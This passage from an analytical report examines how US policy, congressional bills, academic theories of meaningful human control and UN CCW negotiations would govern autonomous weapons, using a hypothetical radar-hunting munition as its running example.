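| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The two gaps in the last column are odd. The plan for using a weapon can change a good deal during years of development, so the second stage would be a natural time to reassess the risk to bystanders. Limits on time and place are still a general requirement for every weapon, though, and the legal review should cover civilians.

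The list has no numbers either. The department wants tests to a standard that reflects the potential consequences of a mistake, and it gives the under secretary for research the job of overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive therefore adds a procedure and a list of subjects to the commission's phrase "properly designed and tested", but it doesn't set the thresholds a system must meet.

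Approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If engineers modify a weapon so that its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those reviewed, it needs a new review. Regional commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, and they need permission before switching an exempt weapon to a use that isn't exempt.

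In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks behind them. Read literally, it doesn't cover the requirement that the design allow appropriate judgment, or the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, because those are in other parts of the directive. But it does remove the review in which senior officials verify that anyone has carried out those duties. Congress has taken some interest in this power. LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the defense act for fiscal year 2026.

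### What is known of its use

In 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, US officials stated that no weapon had yet required the senior review. One explanation is that the United States had not tried to develop an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. Another is that programs took care to keep their weapons classified as semi-autonomous, either by design or by description. Either way, the initial classification had decided every case, and nobody had yet applied the detailed checks to a real weapon.

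Little has become public since. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) linked the question to Replicator, a Pentagon program to field large numbers of inexpensive drones quickly. In July 2026, Just Security wrote that it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, or of any direct official denial. It mentioned one project, Whiplash, that aims to build autonomous armed jet skis and might eventually produce such a weapon.

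The public therefore has almost no evidence of how strict the review is. A process that has rejected several weapons would look much the same to outsiders as one that has never examined any.

### Criticism of the 2023 revision

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reviewed the new version in February 2023 and called it an inadequate response to the dangers. Its main complaint was that a national policy can't replace international law, because other countries don't have to follow it and a later administration can change it. The group also prefers a requirement of meaningful human control to the looser standard of appropriate judgment, and it has long regarded the waiver as a loophole.

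Horowitz presented the revision as a clarification of existing policy that also reflected advances in AI and changes in the Pentagon's organization. The text mostly supports that description. For example, the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" from the 2012 definition's "human operator", but the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

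Some changes were substantive. The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also dropped the 2012 version's statement that a waiver could not remove the legal review, although the separate duty to conduct legal reviews probably has the same effect.

The reply that little has changed addresses the suspicion that the Pentagon quietly loosened its rules. It doesn't address the complaint about international law, because a Pentagon directive can't bind other countries, or the complaint that the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment, because the revision didn't add one.

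ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) similarly objects that the phrase about human judgment is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time, which soon became a practical concern. It asks Congress to require meaningful human oversight of every AI-enabled system involved in lethal force.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, four months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of the company's AI in autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The White House asked for a directive that supports the deliberate adoption of AI, respects the chain of command and fits the administration's wider policy on AI in national security, but it didn't prescribe new wording.

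That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to deploy quickly could easily count two rounds of senior approval as such a barrier. It also demands rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An update could therefore weaken the senior review or add a firmer requirement that people be able to correct a weapon after launch. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and emphasizes command and accountability instead.

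NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this relatively obscure directive became central to an argument in Washington about the military use of AI. The deadline for revising it was 3 September 2026. By early December no revision appears to have become public, so the 2023 version remains the latest one known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publicizing it.

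### The defense bill for 2027

Congress has tried to put part of the standard into law through the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 in June and, as Small Wars Journal reports, sent it to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The provisions on autonomy largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and include substantial portions of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. Kelly voted against the defense bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost.

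The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require more than the directive's central sentence, which says only that a weapon's design must allow such judgment. The Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise" it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also wanted weapons "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The wording is awkward, since people bear responsibility rather than exercise it, but the requirement clearly covers use as well as design.

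The draft then gives the standard more definite content. Covered systems would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators;
- include a way to intervene or terminate;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, applicable treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

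A central repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could matter more than any of the definitions, because near misses show how a weapon fails before anyone dies, and separate units might otherwise not share what they learn. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

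The Arms Control Association notes that the committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also points out that the draft bill relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, even though the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

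Small Wars Journal judged that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the June memorandum if it became law. That is true of whatever the statute covers, since the Pentagon can't change a law. It could still revise its policy on everything else, including what level of judgment it considers appropriate.

The House's text had less on the subject, so the two chambers had to negotiate the outcome. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and on research and testing, have sections on autonomous defenses against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed vessels, but none of their headings refers to a general framework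 for autonomous weapons.

That doesn't settle whether the Senate's provisions survived, because Congress often puts AI policy in later titles. When the final version was released, it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

### The radar example under the American standard

The twelve radar-hunting munitions fall under none of the exemptions because they are autonomous weapons that use lethal force to attack, not defend. Adding a radio link would make them operator-supervised, but they would still need the senior review because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defense. The easy way to avoid the review would be to remove the autonomous mode and restrict the munitions to radars that an operator has already selected.

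Suppose their developers seek approval instead. The limits on time and place should cause little trouble if the munitions reliably stay inside the square and disarm after two hours. The directive allows a weapon to simply stop, so the munitions can meet this requirement without a radio. The controls are a harder case because operators can read the munitions' status and switch functions on and off at the launcher, but not after launch. The directive doesn't specify whether that is enough. If the munitions use AI, the ethical principle about deactivating misbehaving systems is another obstacle, unless an automatic shutdown satisfies it.

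The risk to bystanders will probably be the hardest item to address. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike that hits the right radar but wrecks the clinic next door could count as unintended, even if the munition worked perfectly. Since the munitions can't detect clinics, the developers would have to address this risk in the plan for their use, perhaps by restricting them to deserts and open sea.

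The officials would also have to settle on an error rate, because the directive specifies only "acceptable levels" of risk. The same calculation as for the 2% error rate gives about an 11% chance of at least one wrong strike in twelve dives if they accept 1% per dive, and about 46% if they accept 5%. Either rate could count as "acceptable", since that depends on the mission and on who is deciding.

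If the officials approve the munitions for use over deserts, a commander who launches them over a town violates the policy, even after careful thought. For a launch over a desert, the approval establishes only that the design *allows* appropriate judgment. The commander still has to exercise that judgment, using current information that officials in Washington could not have had years earlier. The senior review, like a theater-level approval, therefore meets few of the conditions for authorizing an attack.

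The Senate committee's draft would probably restrict these munitions much more. Without a communications link, operators can't supervise them, stop them or take manual control, and the explosion destroys a munition's record of target selection unless it has already transmitted the data. Fitting a radio would solve part of this. But air-defense radars tend to be in places where the enemy also jams communications, so the designers would still have to choose what the munition does when the link fails. If it keeps searching for targets, the enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link. If it stops, an enemy with a good jammer can prevent the attack.

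## Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners prefer *meaningful human control* to the American standard. Its wording comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013 the group's head, Richard Moyes, asked the British government to commit to such control over "individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, note an earlier use of the phrase in a 2001/2002 text on robotic warfare, but credit Article 36 with putting it at the center of the debate.

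The group named three requirements for meaningful human control, which *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes. People who plan or carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

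Article 36 left much of the meaning of "meaningful human control" open, partly on purpose. Heather Roff, a researcher who later worked with Moyes, recalled that he privately called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate a ban. Her account appears in *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

The word "meaningful" is easiest to understand from a case it excludes. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target. Hardly anyone would call that meaningful control. People disagree about cases where the person knows something but not everything, or where the weapon acts long after the person presses the button.

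### Three accounts of control

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, list four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention;
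- accountability to a certain standard.

They spread these elements over three periods. Before a war, designers, buyers and trainers make control possible and tell users the conditions in which the weapon behaves predictably. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon should achieve at a specific place and time against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, a system of accountability establishes who answers for failures, and the prospect of being held accountable influences how people behave in the first two periods.

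Roff and Moyes's most demanding requirement is human control over each attack at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to apply the law. A general's order for a whole campaign isn't enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They accept that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, and admit that the law sets no clear limit on how far apart those strikes can be in space or time.

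Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. They regard this pilot as in control, and so reject any definition that implies otherwise. Their own account has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
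2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Design and testing have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

Wide acceptance of a weapon doesn't prove that people control it, which is a weakness in Horowitz and Scharre's method, but the method is a useful check on stricter proposals. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning group of experts, demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody can call back a thrown rock, and that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

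*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this from a single mind to an arrangement of people, machines and procedures, and derives two necessary conditions for control.

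*Tracking* requires the arrangement to be "responsive" to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This depends on how the system would behave if the facts were different. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and if their presence gave the humans a reason to hold fire, its behavior would have to change. Good results alone don't establish tracking. For example, one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

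*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk at the moment of a crash to be responsible for it then, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

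The requirement that one person meet both conditions is important. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of a lack of training. All of them have acted in good faith, but none meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes avoiding such gaps as the purpose of the concept.

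### What control adds to authorization

Unlike authorization, which is an act, control is a continuing relation between people and a weapon. Roff connects the two through a distinction in US military doctrine. *Positive control* ensures that forces carry out authoritative instructions, and *negative control* prevents unauthorized use. Both presuppose that someone has authorized something and concern whether the weapon then operates within that authorization.

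Horowitz and Scharre add the least to the five conditions for a valid authorization. Their second component is close to the knowledge condition. Their third goes further by requiring testing, though a commander can hardly know how a weapon behaves without it. Their components don't include the authority to permit force, the freedom to refuse or a point at which the permission ends, and the two authors expressly accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

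Roff and Moyes also require that the weapon be transparent, that intervention be possible and that every attack have a new order. A good authorization would meet their demand for accurate information. It would also partly meet their demand for timeliness, because they want the user to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. They allow intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", so a reliable timer that disarms the munitions might count.

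A commander who understands the weapon and takes responsibility for using it satisfies the tracing condition. Tracking is harder to satisfy, because a commander's approval doesn't make the weapon respond to the relevant facts. Either the weapon has to respond to those facts, or the commander has to use it where they don't arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the second option. In their example, a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

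### The radar example under the three accounts

None of these authors discusses the launch of the twelve radar-hunting munitions, so the verdicts here are inferences from their accounts.

| Launch | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| At three known radars close together in a desert, for half an hour | Probably controlled, if a timer counts as intervention | Controlled | Controlled |
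| Into the whole square, empty desert, for two hours | Doubtful, because distant strikes look like separate attacks | Controlled, if the commander knows the munitions' error rate | Probably controlled, if the munitions can tell radars from decoys |
| Into the whole square, with a town in it, for two hours | Not controlled | Probably not controlled, because the commander can't judge every possible strike | Not controlled, because the munitions dive whether or not a clinic is nearby |

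The verdicts differ most over the empty desert. Roff and Moyes come close to describing this case when they warn that autonomous weapons could strike widely scattered objects within one class of target. Opposite corners of the square are 28 kilometers apart, and two strikes that far apart, ninety minutes from each other, would be hard to call one attack. If they are two attacks, the second needs its own order, which the munitions can't receive. This argument applies even though nobody lives there. The desert's emptiness matters a great deal on the other two accounts, because it makes the area easier for a commander to judge and leaves few facts that a munition should respond to.

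All three accounts probably rule out the launch over the town, but their remedies differ. Recent pictures of every street might give the commander enough information for a short launch, which would satisfy Horowitz and Scharre. Roff and Moyes would still want smaller attacks, each with its own order. The tracking condition requires either an excluded zone around the town or a munition that can recognize a clinic.

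Tracking also has an odd result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has control, because the weapon responds to the commander's (bad) reasons. It seems to follow that a commander who doesn't care about the clinic controls the twelve munitions, while one who does care has lost control of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control is necessary for a good outcome, but not sufficient. And if the purpose of requiring control is to avoid responsibility gaps, the result is less strange than it looks, since it is clear who is to blame for a deliberate crime. But it means control in this sense protects the people in the clinic only if the law protects them too.

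### Requirements that vary with weapon and setting

Five years after its strict statement, ICRAC published the report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who argue against applying one rule to every weapon because it would be either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government proposed that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, which would leave the weapon unrestrained after launch, even among civilians. Requiring a human to approve every shot would rule out automatic defenses against rockets, for which milder supervision may be enough.

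In their view, human control has to do three jobs. It must prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, make sure that someone is accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. How much control this takes depends on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "if-then" rules that assign one of five levels, adapted from a scheme by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

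1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals that humans set beforehand.

The first two levels are the default. Level 3 may be enough for targets that planners have already identified, or in a structured setting where a human confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 may be enough for defending crewed sites and vehicles. Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons for more control because they make a weapon less predictable. States would have to agree on every exception to the default.

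This scheme can allow a ship's defensive gun and still be strict about a loitering munition, which is an advantage over the uniform rules. The American standard is also flexible, but it differs on who may grant exceptions and what applies without one. By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to choose each target, while the Pentagon's directive lets a few senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own.

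Like the loop terms, the levels rank a person's position in the process, not what the person knows. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by requiring training, as well as software that lets operators find out why it picked a target.

Setting also makes surprisingly little difference to how their scheme rates the radar munitions. Without a radio link, the munitions search for targets at level 5 over both towns and deserts, so they fail in both. They could pass only at level 1, if a human had selected particular radars before launch. A desert may not stay empty for two hours, which is one defense of this result, but that risk is much lower in some deserts than in others.

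### The complaint that nobody knows what it means

Ekelhof wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that, without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". The legal scholar Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), finds the confusion in Article 36's original paper. The group first asks the government to explain how humans will control individual attacks, which is a requirement for using weapons. It then treats the absence of control as the mark of weapons that nobody should develop.

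Roff and Moyes answer that "meaningful" simply indicates that negotiators still have to work out what kind of control is necessary. In the 2024 essay, Roff put much of the blame on other people's misreadings. Roff argued that the concept had always been about processes and rules, never physical control of a weapon, and that it meant the same as the American "appropriate human judgment". The first claim is fair to the 2016 paper, although ICRAC's demand for a means of aborting attacks shows that some supporters did want something close to physical control. The second is harder to accept, because Roff and Moyes forbid a weapon to move from one attack to another without a human order, and the Pentagon's directive has no such rule.

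The vagueness is also narrower than the complaint suggests. Under all three accounts, the person with the light bulb lacks control, and somebody must understand the weapon and the place where it will act. The accounts differ on how much a person may settle in advance. Zamani concludes that the concept works better as a framework for design rules, legal reviews and safeguards than as a test on the battlefield. Using it this way would probably make it easier to apply, but it wouldn't help a commander who has an approved weapon and must decide whether to launch it now.

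### Control spread over an organization

Merel Ekelhof also objects that people look for control in the wrong place. Her 2018 post for the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons*, comes from a research project that included conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The post follows an F-16 pilot ordered to hit a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, under thick cloud and in heavy rain.

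Before takeoff the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and the weather forecast. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound, probably never sees it, and presses the release switch when a computer suggests it. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already gathered the intelligence and analyzed the law, and the pilot does neither at any of the six steps of the attack.

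Considered alone, the pilot of a crewed aircraft is uncomfortably similar to the person who presses a button to fire whenever a light bulb comes on, although most people would assume that the pilot has meaningful control. Many people make critical targeting decisions at different times, and some of them approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof therefore concludes that one should ask how the military organization as a whole ensures control over these decisions.

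Roorda (2015) drew a similar lesson for autonomous weapons in *NATO's targeting process*, arguing that existing procedures for planning attacks can keep these weapons under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require anyone to be close to the attack in space or time. But they doubt that the procedures are enough, because an official duty to understand a weapon doesn't guarantee that anyone does. A general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, what supervision it needs, whether the staff can switch it off, how well it resists hacking and how well its operators are trained.

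Ekelhof's description of the F-16 mission is convincing, but it supports less autonomy than it might seem to. In that mission, somebody had established that the compound was a military target and had estimated the harm around it. One person's ignorance of these things may be acceptable if a colleague knows them, but in the radar launch, nobody in the organization knows them about the radar a munition finds.

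### Readings that ask too much

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Wood argues that some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". If a person must be directly involved in every individual attack, no weapon that acts unsupervised can meet the requirement, including some missile defenses that have been in service for years. Wood adds that even a munition that releases several warheads might not meet it, because each impact could count as an attack. That last point doesn't apply to Roff and Moyes, who let one attack cover several targets. The rest of the criticism applies to anyone who demands a human in or on the loop for every engagement.

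Wood also argues against the tracking condition, using the example of an office thermostat. If its owner expects a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room, the owner has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. The owner still controls the thermostat, and if the room stays cold, the owner has merely forgotten to adjust it. Wood concludes that people can control a tool that doesn't track their moral reasons, and points out that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons.

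Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that their account covers the whole arrangement, including the owner, who can respond to the colleague's illness. But Wood considers a version in which the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. The arrangement then can't respond to anything that happens later, yet the owner still seems responsible for failing to plan ahead. Tracing explains that responsibility well enough without tracking, so the objection somewhat weakens their account.

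Wood proposes that people control the weapon by setting limits before launch, such as its range, the place and time of the attack, the sensors it uses, the certainty required for a strike, and a list of objects it must not hit. If competent users can reasonably foresee the results, Wood considers the weapon an extension of their will. Wood contrasts this with software whose recommendations people follow without thinking, giving up their own judgment even though they fire the weapon themselves.

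One of Wood's examples closely resembles the radar launch. A soldier who wants to destroy every armored vehicle in a grid square sends a weapon that can do so but may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The soldier takes precautions, such as attacking at night, but the weapon still hits a bulldozer. Wood considers the weapon controlled, much like a grenade thrown into a building that may contain civilians. By this reasoning, a commander who understands the twelve munitions controls them even over a town, and whether the launch is permissible is a separate question.

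Wood's view makes control easy to have. According to Wood, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally. That matches ordinary speech. But if a reckless shooter has meaningful control, requiring it protects very few people, and the protection has to come from humanitarian law and the demand for competence. Wood and those who define control more strictly therefore disagree partly about whether safeguards belong in the definition of control or in separate rules about when to use a weapon that people control.

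### Mindful control and embedded judgment

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful". He argues that an armed force can have all the equipment of meaningful control, including a kill switch, without any obligation to use it attentively. Mindful users are present, conscious and undistracted. They notice when they are too tired to decide, when they lack information and when they are trusting a machine too readily. An interface could support this by making users check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an attack. He concedes that it may be too late to change the term, but suggests that investigators could still ask after an incident whether the user had been attentive.

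Mindfulness addresses the light-bulb case well but not the F-16 case, because even a perfectly attentive pilot can't see through cloud. It also helps little with the radar launch, because the commander can be mindful for a whole day before launch, but attention changes nothing during the two hours that follow. Holland Michel calls mindfulness a measurable standard but offers no measure of it.

The other proposal shifts attention away from the user. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* imagines a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. The public then discusses only whether the operator had control, and the article objects that this overlooks important choices that designers and campaign planners made long before. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* develops this idea by dividing human judgment among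 three groups. Developers exercise it when they choose training data and design the interface, and commanders when they decide whether to use the weapon and set its limits. Operators guide and observe the weapon and stop it if necessary. In some ways they have the least control, because they get tired, trust the machine too much or can't keep up with it.

The scheme is more practical than changing the adjective because a military can list these decisions and assign each one to somebody. It also carries the risk, identified by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that people each judge a part without anyone understanding the whole. It would be sensible to add their tracing condition, which requires at least one person in the chain to know what the weapon can do and accept the blame for what it does.

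The developers of the radar munitions can decide how closely a signal must match the target profile before a munition dives. But they decide this years in advance and can't take account of a clinic in a town they have never heard of. The operators lose contact with the munitions at launch, so only the commander and the staff can make the judgment about the clinic.

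## What governments have agreed and still dispute

Governments have debated how much of that judgment the rules should demand, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the 1980 convention as a framework with five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

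From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons worked under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. This let delegations discuss wording before deciding whether it would end up in a treaty. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. After 30 days of formal meetings, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report is not binding, but it gives later talks an agreed definition and a list of measures to start from.

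### The agreed definition

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On the last day, the chair stated for the record that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its crew normally picks the targets.

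The chair also clarified what a "specific group of targets" is, which the US commission had left open. According to a United Nations transcript, it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system makes its own choice. The Pentagon draws nearly the same distinction. "Air-defense radars in this square" is a class, so the twelve munitions in the radar example are autonomous weapons under the UN definition too.

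Other parts of the definition are looser. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which meant that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. The final version requires only that components be "operating together". EJIL: Talk! points out that in a military network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, it can be impossible to determine in advance which of them belong to the weapon and so must be included in a state's legal review. The chair had told delegations on 31 August that the two phrases meant the same and that the new one avoided terms they might understand differently. Avoiding those terms leaves the disagreement unresolved, so it is likely to come back.

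### What "context-appropriate" control would require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what the drafters intended before the last round of changes. It says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, and lists measures that states "should" take. The last column of the table applies these measures to the radar launch.

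| Measure | What it would require | The twelve munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A human assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of the weapon's own target selection, and considers the ethics | Met, if the commander does this for the whole square before launch |
| Limits on scale | Limits on target types, duration, area or number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects | The order sets all four limits, which may be enough over a desert but probably not over a town |
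| Mission parameters | The system can't significantly change them without a human, including by learning during the mission | Met, because the target profile is fixed |
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself | Met by a reliable timer |
| Perimeter | The weapon stays in a defined area and attacks only military objects | Met on paper, though a civilian transmitter may match the target profile |

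Because the drafters wrote "and/or", a weapon that nobody can reach after launch complies if it shuts itself down. If they had written "and", every autonomous weapon would have needed some way for people to switch it off during the mission, and the radar munitions would not have complied.

The December text also contains prohibitions. The most important one for this example forbids using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A two-hour launch over a town with an unknown number of radars would be hard to defend under that rule. For designers and buyers, the text recommends legal reviews, a further review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets, and tests that include realistic simulations. It also recommends that controls be understandable and that states train users and try to reduce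 automation bias. Like the Pentagon's directive, the text gives no numbers for any of this.

The December text covers four of the five conditions for a valid authorization: authority, knowledge, specificity and an end. It omits the freedom to refuse, although reducing automation bias would help with that.

The phrase doesn't settle when a human must exercise judgment. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that, at a consultation in 2025, the chair asked delegations whether the phrase acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If it does, a careful launch order can be enough; otherwise, the phrase rules out most of the weapons that the definition covers.

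### What changed before the report was adopted

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control. By December 2025, the draft had replaced this prohibition with a list of things that states should do. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to this change and to the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users.

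The chair's draft of July 2026 included those four requirements again, but not all of them stayed in the text. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the American and Russian delegations reworked the draft behind closed doors for almost 15 hours on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

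The last deletion would have mattered most to the radar launch, since nobody can review a radar that a munition finds on its own. Removing "reliable" is odder, because the White House had demanded reliable AI from its own national security agencies three months earlier. The United States therefore probably objected more to accepting an international standard of reliability than to reliability itself.

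The central phrase also changed, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the drafters to attach "human" to both nouns. If the text doesn't specify whose control it means, a state could argue that a weapon's own software provides it. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate from Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

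Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### How much human involvement is enough

The **United States** accepts human judgment exercised before launch, as its directive shows. It prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the United States and Russia both argue that existing law is sufficient. On the American view, the radar launch could be acceptable over a desert if the munitions had passed the senior review.

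**Russia** agrees that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law. But its delegate told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control, and that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions. Russia would therefore judge for itself whether its control was sufficient. A commander who launched the twelve munitions over a town might break humanitarian law, but would break no separate rule about control.

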